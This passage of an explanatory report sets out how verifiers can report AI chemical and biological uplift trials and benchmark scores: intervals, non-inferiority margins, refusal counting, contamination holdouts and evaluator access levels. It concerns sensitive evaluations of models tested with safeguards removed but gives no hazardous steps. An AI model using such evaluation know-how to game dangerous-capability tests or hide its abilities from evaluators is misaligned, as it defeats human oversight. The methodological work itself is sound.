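In the invented trial, 10 of 40 novices (25%) succeeded with the model and 6 of 40 (15%) succeeded with internet search alone. The verifier can report this as a difference of 10 percentage points or a ratio of 1.7. Readers also need the 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. With only 80 people, the interval is wide, from −7 to +27 points for the difference and from 0.7 to 4.2 for the ratio.

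The first interval includes zero, so the result is "not significant", which means only that the trial could not distinguish the effect from zero. Small trials rarely can. A newspaper might report the result as showing that AI gives no uplift, but the data are also compatible with a model that makes novices four times as likely to succeed. With 40 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised the success rate from 15% to about 43%. This smallest detectable effect is worth publishing because it shows readers how much the trial could have missed.

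A claim of "no meaningful uplift" needs a different test. Before the trial, the verifier chooses a margin, the smallest gain it would consider serious. Afterwards, it checks whether the upper end of the interval is below that margin. Medical researchers use the same approach to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an expensive one. The verifier's margin was 20 points and its interval reaches 27, so it cannot make the claim. A large enough trial with the same success rates would support the claim.

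| People in each group | Gain | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Whole interval below 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 points | −7 to +27 | No | No |
| 400 | 10 points | +4.5 to +15.5 | Yes | Yes |

The observed gain is the same in both trials, but the large trial is more reassuring because it rules out a gain of 20 points. A verifier that looked only at statistical significance would nevertheless announce uplift after the large trial and no uplift after the small one.

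Ruling out a gain takes a large trial. If the true gain is 10 points, the verifier needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of getting the whole interval below a 20-point margin. A verifier that cannot run a trial that large should publish the interval and not claim that uplift is absent. The verifier should also publish the margin before it has any results, since the small trial would have passed with a margin of 30 points.

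The guidelines recommend reporting effect sizes with intervals rather than a yes-or-no verdict on significance. They also propose a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This protects well against reporting an effect that isn't there. But if readers take "not significant" to mean "safe", a stricter threshold makes it easier to call a dangerous model safe. Under the margin test it makes this harder, because the invented trial's interval would widen to between −15 and +35 points and the verifier would need still more people to claim safety.

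### A margin that guards against false alarms

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest uplift studies so far, by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants, who had limited training in the relevant science, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which nobody carried out. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

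The researchers decided in advance what would count as "material uplift". The gain on some measure had to be statistically significant, after correcting for the number of comparisons, and at least 10% of the measure's full range. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. No measure met this rule in biology, which had 139 participants. Only the radiological plans met it, and Amazon then retrained and retested the model until it fell below the limits.

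This rule also has a margin, but Gupta and colleagues required evidence that the gain was large, whereas a claim of no meaningful uplift requires evidence that it was small. Each extra condition makes a real effect harder to confirm. The rule is a reasonable way to decide where a developer should add extra protections first, but it is weaker as reassurance, because "no material uplift" in biology could mean either that the effect was small or that the study measured it too imprecisely to confirm it.

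### The trials of 2024 and 2025, and how people read them

In a study that RAND published in 2024, 45 people planned an attack with either the internet alone or the internet plus a model. Experts' ratings of the plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Gupta and colleagues give a p-value of 0.64 and count 15 teams. Because RAND assigned whole teams to each condition, the comparison had only 15 units and could have detected only a very large effect. The small gains in OpenAI's GPT-4 study from the same year were not significant either.

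Peppin and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, but the trials did not show that by the margin test. Their second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on statistical significance. They point out that information is only one stage of an attack, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. A real gain in planning might therefore add little to the chance of success. They also acknowledge that RAND presented its result as exploratory and did not rule out a different result for later models.

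Later papers have confused even basic facts about these trials. Peppin and colleagues list the models in RAND's study as "not specified", while Gupta and colleagues say it tested GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues also write that OpenAI's study had no control group, although half of its participants had only the internet. A reader who relies on such summaries could dismiss a controlled trial as uncontrolled. A verifier can prevent this by putting the trial's design in the same short statement as its result.

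Anthropic's trials asked people to plan how to acquire a weapon. The company reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3, but gave no sample size or clear account of significance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, write that later trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, citing examples with 8 to 10 participants.

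Small trials led to opposite conclusions. Readers of the 2024 studies asked whether anyone had proved uplift, and no one had. Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule uplift out. If a verifier publishes the interval, readers can judge both whether uplift has been proved and whether it can be ruled out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most informative public trial so far ran between June and August 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Participants did physical work in a laboratory, whereas most earlier studies had graded plans on paper. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier laboratory pilot that gave people either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, but the pilot was too small to yield statistically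 significant results.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks with non-pathogenic materials, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks stood in for a longer procedure that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Participants received no instruction in technique and had to work out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block hazardous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before the researchers assigned the groups.

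The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models completed them, compared with five of the 76 without. The table shows four ways of summarising the trial.

| Comparison | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, fixed in advance | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| "Typical" task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
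| The one task with the clearest gain, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

Someone could quote the last row, which is statistically significant, to show that AI helps novices, or the first row to show the opposite. Hong and colleagues publicly registered the main outcome before the participants started, so they could not quietly replace it with a more interesting result. They turned to the pooled estimate in the second row because so few people finished, and they label it as an analysis devised afterwards. It gives an 85.5% probability that the models helped at least somewhat.

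The low completion rate weakened the trial. The researchers chose its size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They write that it was "underpowered" and that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. Whether the second claim holds depends on how the effect is measured. In percentage points, the true effect could range from roughly a loss of 10 to a gain of 7, so the trial would meet a limit of 10 points on the gain. As a ratio, the upper end is 2.62, so the trial would not meet a limit of "less than double".

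When successes are rare, the ratio of success rates is usually more relevant than the difference between them. If a thousand people tried something at which 1% succeed, a model that raised the rate to 3% would turn 10 successes into 30, although the difference is only two percentage points. But a ratio based on four successes in one group and five in the other is very unstable, because one more success in either group would change it noticeably. A verifier should therefore set a margin for both the ratio and the difference, and report both.

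Outsiders can check an unusual amount of this trial. The analysis code is public, and the main outcome and planned analyses are on a public registry. An independent statistician assigned people to groups with a program that uses random numbers published by an American government agency, so others can confirm that nobody rigged the allocation. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues also disclose changes they made along the way, such as lowering the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level after the laboratory work ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

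The result applies to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, partly because novices will become better at using them. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. The paper was published about six months after the last session, whereas SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a verifier can rarely finish a laboratory trial before a release. It will usually have to cite a trial of an older model and state how the new one differs.

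### "4.16 times more accurate"

In the same month, Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, published a study of computer-based tasks. It covered eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. The main result was that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, not the proportion of correct answers. Accuracy rose by 12 points, from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times the original rate. An odds ratio is fairly close to the ratio of the two percentages when success rates are low, but it can be far higher when success is common. If half the novices had succeeded without help, the same odds ratio would mean a rise from 50% to about 81%, or 1.6 times the original rate. A verifier should therefore publish the two percentages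 alongside whatever summary it prefers.

The study was also only partly randomised. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without the models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds each worked under one condition. Still, the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, and chance is unlikely to explain so large an effect.

Both research teams used models of the same generation, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. One found a large gain in tasks done on screen, while the other found little or none on its main outcome in the laboratory. These results are compatible, because a model can supply an answer more easily than manual skill. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often outscored novices who used them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. Hong and colleagues suspected something similar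 of their own novices.

A statement about uplift should therefore specify whether the task was on screen or hands-on, which reveals nothing about the task's content. Many practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), called on-screen tasks highly dubious substitutes for realistic threats. The laboratory result is stronger evidence of what novices can physically do. The on-screen result is more relevant to planning and troubleshooting, which are only part of the work.

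### Search engines that answer with AI

In these trials, "internet only" meant an internet without AI, which is increasingly hard to find. Search engines now show an AI-generated answer above their results, and AI-written pages appear among the results. Hong and colleagues blocked all known AI tools, including search engine summaries, on participants' devices and on the network. Zhang and colleagues told people to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI overview.

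Blocking is never perfect, and a model looks safer than it is when people in the search group use it anyway. Suppose 8 of the 40 people in the invented verifier's search group secretly used the model and did as well as those who were allowed to. The success rate with search alone would then be 12.5%, not the 15% measured for the whole group. The model's real gain would be 12.5 percentage points instead of 10, and the ratio 2 instead of 1.7. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

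A verifier could instead let the second group search as people do now, with AI answers included. That is a reasonable comparison, but it changes as search engines improve. In the next table, search engines adopt each year's new model a year later.

| Year | Success with that year's search | Success with the new model | Gain reported that year | Gain over search in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 10 points | 10 points |
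| 2 | 25% | 35% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 35% | 45% | 10 points | 30 points |

Every annual statement would report the same modest gain, and the ratio would fall from 1.7 to 1.3, while the share of novices who succeed would have tripled from 15% to 45%. Each developer could truthfully say that its new model adds little to what is already available.

The right comparator depends on the decision. For a developer about to release a model, a comparison with current tools shows what the release would change. For a government deciding whether to tighten controls on laboratory supplies, a comparison with an internet without AI shows how much AI has changed in total. Adding a third group would let the verifier report both comparisons, but it would require 50% more volunteers.

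The comparator needs a date and a description. McCaslin and colleagues note that testers sometimes define it as "2023 level online resources", which is ambiguous because chatbots were already popular in 2023. "Internet search with AI answers blocked, September 2026" is clearer and reveals nothing sensitive.

### What to publish and what to hold back

The invented verifier could publish everything in the following table without describing its task.

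| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | 40 people with the model and internet search, 40 with search alone, assigned at random |
| Participants | Adults without laboratory training, who all had the same introduction to chatbots |
| Model | Version 3, with safeguards off |
| Comparator | Internet search with AI answers blocked, September 2026 |
| Main outcome | Completing a hands-on stand-in task in the time allowed, chosen before recruitment |
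| Success rates | 25% with the model, 15% without |
| Difference | +10 points (95% interval −7 to +27) |
| Ratio | 1.7 (95% interval 0.7 to 4.2) |
| Smallest detectable effect | A rise from 15% to about 43% |
| Margin | 20 points, chosen before the trial; the result does not rule out a gain this large |

McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting most of the same design details, including how evaluators recruited participants, how they defined "novice", and the trial's statistical power. They also recommend reporting how evaluators tried to stop the search group from using AI, and any notable failures. This can fit in one sentence and is safe to publish.

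The verifier should above all withhold where the novices got stuck. If the trial's task resembles a hazardous one, an attacker could use a list of the steps that defeated most people to decide where to hire an expert or spend money, and a list of the steps where the model helped most to decide what to ask it. The verifier should also withhold chat logs, successful prompts and the sources that participants found useful. The developer needs some of this information to improve its safeguards, but the public does not.

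Hong and colleagues published much more, including results for each task and for individual steps. Their materials were non-pathogenic, and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. A verifier working on something closer to a weapon could not assume that publication would be authorised, but it could still report partial progress without naming any step. For example, it could report that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 recorded steps, as happened in the laboratory trial. That would give readers most of what the detailed charts show about uplift without revealing which steps were hard.

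A report that withholds the steps can hide how close novices came to succeeding. Suppose most novices with the model failed only at the last step, while most with search alone failed at the first. Both groups might have equally low success rates, but a slightly better model could greatly raise the first group's rate. To warn readers without identifying the obstacle, the verifier could also report how far the median person in each group got, as a share of all the steps. Before the trial, it should commit to reporting this figure, so that including it doesn't signal a worrying result.

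## Counts and test scores without the questions

An uplift trial takes months and needs many volunteers, whereas a verifier can run a benchmark in days. The invented verifier's result of 124 tasks out of 200 is typical of such tests. A misuser gains almost nothing from the count, but a legislator also learns very little from it alone.

### What 124 of 200 leaves open

The model solved 62% of these tasks. That figure estimates how it would do on all the similar tasks the verifier might have written, with a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, which gives the range of 55% to 69%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks. The range is valid only if the 200 tasks are a fair sample. If the verifier had kept only tasks that earlier models failed, the score would be a poor guide to how the model does on the tasks the verifier discarded.

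The 62% score also doesn't show how hard the tasks are. The specialists' median of 45% helps, because it shows that people in the field find them difficult. But specialists rarely have time for a whole test, and one who solved nine of 20 tasks would score 45% with a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The verifier should therefore publish how many specialists took part, how many tasks each attempted and whether they could use the internet.

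A test score is weakest as evidence on the most important question, which is whether the model could help someone do harm. Suppose a project needs ten different tasks done correctly in a row, and the model gets each one right 62% of the time. It would complete all ten less than 1% of the time. If the user could notice each failure and try once more, the figure would rise to about 21%, but a benchmark that scores each question separately doesn't measure whether a user would notice the failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses similar reasoning about compounding errors to justify high thresholds on some of its tests.

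### The STREAM checklist

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists the facts that would let a reader interpret such a score. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability |
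| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered, and how the testers chose them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty, and how many times the testers ran the test |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human specialists were and how the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What finding would show the conclusion to be false |

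A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. At most 23 criteria normally apply to a single test, because some concern human graders and others automated ones, and a test with a human baseline has different criteria from a test without one.

Several criteria cover details that look minor but can change a score a great deal, and these details can be reported without revealing any questions. McCaslin and colleagues ask who wrote the answer key, whether graders knew which answers came from a model, and how often graders disagreed. For automated grading, they ask whether anyone compared the grader with human experts, and they cite research in which automated graders favoured answers from their own family of models.

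The standard also asks testers to say in advance what each score would mean. In one of its examples, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, so more testing is needed. The invented verifier could describe its own 65% threshold in the same way.

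STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a badly designed test. A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a model is safe.

### An example question with the content removed

McCaslin and colleagues also want at least one sample question with an answer, and they accept heavy redaction. Their example blacks out the names and technical content, but the reader can still see that the answer must be a detailed plan in several parts, roughly how many words each hidden passage contains, and that the question ranks at the 54th percentile for difficulty. The invented verifier could publish a redacted puzzle about clocks in the same way.

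> Task 117. A clock of type [redacted] loses time after this repair: [nine steps redacted, about 250 words]. Find the faulty step and explain how to correct it. Sample answer: [redacted, about 80 words]. Three of 11 specialists solved this task. It is harder than 54% of the tasks in the set.

A reader learns that the task requires diagnosis as well as recall, that the answer is a paragraph rather than a multiple-choice option, and that most specialists fail. The percentile is less informative than it seems because it ranks the task only against others in the same set, so a task at the 54th percentile of an easy test is still easy. The specialists' results show how hard the task is, so the verifier should publish them along with the percentile.

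The verifier also has to choose the example fairly. Before testing the model, it could draw one at random from the middle third of the set, ranked by difficulty, and replace it only if redaction could not make it safe. If it picked the example afterwards, it could choose a task that made the test look harder or more harmless than it was.

### Three developers' reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's on o3, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and then settled disagreements with the third. They sent their findings to the companies for comment. McCaslin and Righetti had helped write STREAM. The three reports came out before the standard existed, so the information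 they lacked doesn't mean the companies broke a rule.

Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No single report came close to 16. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in its write-up of one test, but only 8 of 22 in its write-up of another. Gemini's best result was 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different things, so each could have improved its report by including what a competitor had. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

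None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no description of a concrete finding that would overturn the company's conclusion. Caution about hazards may explain some of these gaps, but a company can state what would change its conclusion without describing any questions.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from SecureBio, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks the one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling, which would have hidden the difference. SecureBio published its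 recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

Scores in the two formats differ partly because of guessing. With five statements per question, a random guesser would score 20% in the easy format and about 3% in the hard one. Human virologists averaged 22.1% in the hard format. Comparing that figure with a model's 59% in the easy format would greatly exaggerate the model's lead. Reed and colleagues make a comparison of this kind when they add human scores to Gemini's results, though they warn readers about the mismatch in a caption.

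### SecureBio's margins and percentiles

SecureBio's own reports give more than a bare score. In April 2026 SecureBio published these results for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

| Test | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% ± 0.3% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% ± 0.5% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% ± 0.2% | 0.1% |
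| World-Class Bio | 53.2% ± 0.6% | 4.9% |

The printed margins look too small to be sampling error. The virology test has 322 questions, so its sampling error can be as large as 5.5 points either way, but the printed margin is 0.3. SecureBio doesn't define the ± beside the score, but it ran the test at least ten times. Even if ten runs counted as 3,220 separate questions, the margin would be about 1.7 points. The printed margin therefore almost certainly describes how much the average would move if the same model answered the same questions again. World-Class Bio has 96 questions, with a printed margin of 0.6 points and a sampling margin of up to 10.

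Both margins are legitimate. The small one is right for comparing GPT-5.5 with another model on this exact test, while the large one applies to a claim that the model can solve about half of all problems like these. A journalist who reads "52.0% ± 0.3%" will probably take it as the second claim. The verifier could prevent this misreading by writing something like "± 0.3 across repeated runs; about ± 5.5 if we had written different questions". Readers can't work out the second figure themselves unless the verifier also gives the number of questions, and SecureBio's descriptions of the four tests give it for only two.

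The distinction also matters for comparisons over time. Suppose last year's model solved 110 of the invented verifier's 200 tasks. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the rise from 110 to 124 is a gain of 7 percentage points with a margin of error of nearly 10, so it might be luck. But both models attempted the same tasks. If the new model solved 20 that the old one failed and failed 6 that the old one solved, the margin shrinks to about 5 points and the improvement is probably real. Reporting the 20 tasks gained and 6 lost is safe and far more informative than reporting only the two totals.

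SecureBio also places GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile of human specialists on all four tests, meaning that it beat everyone who took them. Percentiles are easy to understand, but this one doesn't show how large the lead was. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat every specialist on these tests, so percentiles would show no progress between the two models even where the scores rose.

The top percentile also depends on who took the test and how many questions they answered. On World-Class Bio, a chart caption notes an exception, a specialist who outscored the model but answered only two questions. Someone who gets 45% of questions right on average has a one-in-five chance of getting both right. SecureBio was right not to make much of this exception, but setting a minimum number of answers beforehand would have avoided the problem.

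### Three ways to count a refusal

Suppose the invented verifier's model refused 20 of the 200 tasks, solved 124 and failed 56. Counting the refusals as failures gives a score of 62%, leaving them out gives 69% (124 of 180), and counting them as successes gives 72%. The verifier's threshold is 65%, so its verdict depends on how it counts refusals.

Counting refusals as failures shows what an ordinary user would get from the model. Leaving them out gives an estimate of the model's underlying ability, provided that the refused questions were as hard as the rest. Counting them as successes, as OpenAI does on one private test, gives an upper bound. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 scored 65% on that test without the adjustment and 83.8% with it, against a threshold of 80%.

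SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores exclude the questions a model refused, which can produce odd rankings. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test after refusing more than 90% of it. The questions it answered were presumably among the mildest, so its score is hardly comparable with GPT-5.5's. To warn readers, SecureBio fades any result on its charts where the model refused more than a quarter of the questions.

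Some answers don't fit either category, because GPT-5.5 sometimes gave useful information while refusing. On one of SecureBio's multi-step tasks, every run contained a refusal, but the model still earned points. A corrected score that drops all such runs can understate what a user would learn. Instead of a single percentage, the verifier could publish four counts: solved, failed, refused outright, and refused but partly answered. Anyone could then calculate whichever score they preferred.

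### Why GPT-5.5's score changed

SecureBio's summer 2026 summary of GPT-5.6 Sol reported a score of 68% on World-Class Bio, "about nine percentage points above" GPT-5.5. But SecureBio's April report had given GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2%, nearly 15 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. A reader who compared the two documents would suspect an arithmetic error.

The GPT-5.6 card includes the missing number. It gives scores of 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.7% for GPT-5.5, a difference of 8.6 points, so the subtraction was right. But GPT-5.5's score had risen by 6.5 points since April, and neither the summary nor the card explains why.

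Repeated runs differ by well under a point, too little to explain the gap in scores. Refusals are not enough to explain it either. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions, and its score would rise only to about 56% if those were left out, or to about 58% if they were counted as correct. The software around the model probably made little difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on this test both with and without Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

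The most likely explanation is that SecureBio tested a different version. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that the versions SecureBio had examined "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to run the tests again on the released one. A change in the automated grading or the settings is also possible. If the difference between versions was responsible, the April statement understated the released model's score by more than ten times its stated margin of error. That margin covered only chance variation in one version's answers, not the difference between that version and the released model.

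The size of the reported improvement also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol is either 9 or 15 points better than its predecessor, and both sets of figures are public, with no note connecting them. SecureBio promises to publish errata when it finds errors or changes its opinion, but a rerun on a newer version is arguably neither. A verifier that replaces an old score should publish the old figure, the new figure and the reason together, which would take only one line.

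Similar confusion can arise when two organisations use tests with the same name. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported 55.5% on SecureBio's virology questions, while SecureBio's strongest result was 53.5%. OpenAI used 350 questions, but in April SecureBio had described the test as having 322. The scores are close, but neither is a replication of the other.

### Questions the developer never sees

SecureBio checks for leaked questions by regularly comparing models' scores on the "holdout" tasks it keeps private with their scores on the rest of each test. Its tests also contain canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make a leaked file easier to find. A model that can recite one has probably seen the file in training.

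The invented verifier could split its tasks at random, sharing 150 with developers under contract and holding back 50. Suppose the model solves 99 of the shared tasks (66%) and 25 of the others (50%). The 16-point gap could be a sign of contamination, but its margin of error is also about 16 points. Holding back 100 tasks would reduce the margin only to 13 or 14 points, so modest contamination is hard to detect with a test of this size. The verifier would learn more by checking several models. If models from developers who never received the shared tasks do equally well on both sets, this model's gap is harder to attribute to chance.

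Publishing both scores is usually safe if the split is random. But if the verifier held back all the tasks on one subject, readers could use the second score to work out how the model did on that subject, just as they could by subtraction.

### When a test stops telling models apart

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the biological tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests, models scored mostly below expert level in early 2023 but clearly above it by the time of the review.

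Ho and Berg conclude that a poor score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous" because real work is messier than any exam. They illustrate this with a test that asks the model to find errors planted in published laboratory procedures. Someone with bad intentions could read the correct version instead. They think the virology test is more informative because it asks about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from written questions.

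Ho and Berg also complain about opacity. For one trial, Anthropic reported a baseline score of 25% and defined serious concern as a fivefold rise. That would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the maximum is 100%, and Anthropic had not stated the maximum. Publishing the scale would not help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept that hazards justify withholding some details, but they doubt that this explains all the omissions, and they say readers can do little more than take the developers' word. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

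A model can beat the experts on a test without saturating it. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic called the virology test saturated because its model had passed the human baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and it would be implausible for half the questions to have faulty answers. Later results support them, with the best score reaching 52.0% in April 2026 and about 55% in July.

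OpenAI's explanation of some of its own results is open to the same objection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on a test of 156 troubleshooting questions, lower than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggested that the test might be saturated and the difference might be noise. Noise is plausible, but saturation at 48% would mean that about half the questions were unanswerable or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so the test would have been poor from the start. Saturation is more believable for a 60-question test on which the best new model scored 84.1% with refusals counted as correct.

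A verifier can help readers judge saturation by publishing an estimate of the highest achievable score. Suppose independent reviewers could not agree on the answers to 12 of the invented verifier's 200 tasks. The practical maximum would be about 188, or 94%, so a model at 62% would have plenty of room to improve, and next year's score would still be informative. Once models approach 94%, the verifier needs harder tasks or a harder format. OpenAI made the format harder for 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures by rewriting them to require short written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on the new version, below the 80th-percentile specialist score of 54%.

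## Stating how hard the testers tried, who they were and what access they had

GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.5% on OpenAI's rewritten laboratory questions measures what one team got out of the model with particular prompts, tools and settings. Another team might have got more, and someone who means harm may have months to work and no release date to meet. A verifier that reports a weak result therefore has to persuade readers that weak testing did not cause it, and it cannot do so by showing them the tasks.

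A public statement can describe the test conditions, most of which are of no use to an attacker. The miss rate depends on these conditions and largely determines how informative a "below" verdict is.

### What SecureBio disclosed about two OpenAI models

SecureBio gave most of these conditions in its report on GPT-5.5. Its post on GPT-5.6 Sol is a summary that refers readers to a fuller report for the methods, so that report may fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column.

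| Condition | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Two pre-release versions | Several, with results for the stated launch candidate |
| Outer filters | Off | Off |
| Refusal training | Present | Present in the launch candidate, absent from a second form |
| Tools | Code, web search and specialist software, depending on the task | OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with some tests repeated without it |
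| Dates of access | 2 to 9 April | Not given |
| Manual testing | About 22 hours | Hours not given |
| Testers | Three staff scientists with doctorates | Staff with expertise in three named fields |
| Developer's part | Not described | Suggested ways to get the best performance |
| Funding | Not given in the main text | Not given |

The 22 hours come to about seven per scientist, spread over two versions of the model. That overstates how much they could search, because GPT-5.5 refused so often that two of the three found it difficult to establish how much it knew in their own specialities. It also refused often on most parts of a nine-task test with specialist software. SecureBio ran those tasks at least 20 times each, compared with ten for other models, but the extra runs mostly produced more refusals. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 seemed to do about as well as the leading models, but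 so few answers remained that SecureBio thought it hard to conclude anything.

SecureBio also had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training. The launch candidate refused one hazardous computer-based task outright, while the version without refusal training got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on it. The testers and the task were the same, so the difference in results came from which version they could access.

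Both results are useful, but readers can misinterpret them if they don't know which version a sentence describes. SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.5 "may uplift experienced actors", and that GPT-5.6 Sol "provided meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both good and harmful uses. The newer model may be more helpful to experts, or the scientists may have seen more of what it could do because they examined it by hand in the version without refusal training.

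### A week against twenty working days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 spanned six weekdays. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 15 weekdays passed between first access and the final report, which is longer than for the other models but still less than 20.

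Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build software around the model or rerun tests that failed. A verifier such as SecureBio can do more in a week because its tests are already written. Long testing windows cause delay, and the model may also change so much before release that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

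Time is one of three criteria Charnock and colleagues use to grade access. Their levels have names confusingly similar to the AI Assurance Levels, but they describe how much access the developer allowed, not how much confidence the work justifies.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its reasoning, with filters on or off and in a form without refusal training | Mostly outlines, such as topics left out of the training data | At least 20 |
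| AL2 | Also train it further on their own data and see the probabilities behind its words | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

The GPT-5.5 assessment falls short of AL1 because it gave testers fewer days than AL1 calls for and because SecureBio does not describe a version without refusal training. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 matches current best practice and that developers could already offer AL2. As far as they know, nobody outside a company has had AL3 access to a model whose inner workings are private.

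A label such as AL2 saves space, but a verifier should also give the number of days and expert hours. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of staff stays the same, so more days mean more expert hours. But two people with a model for 20 days may do less than ten people with it for five, and a reader can't tell this from the number of days alone.

### AEF-1 and the rules SecureBio sets itself

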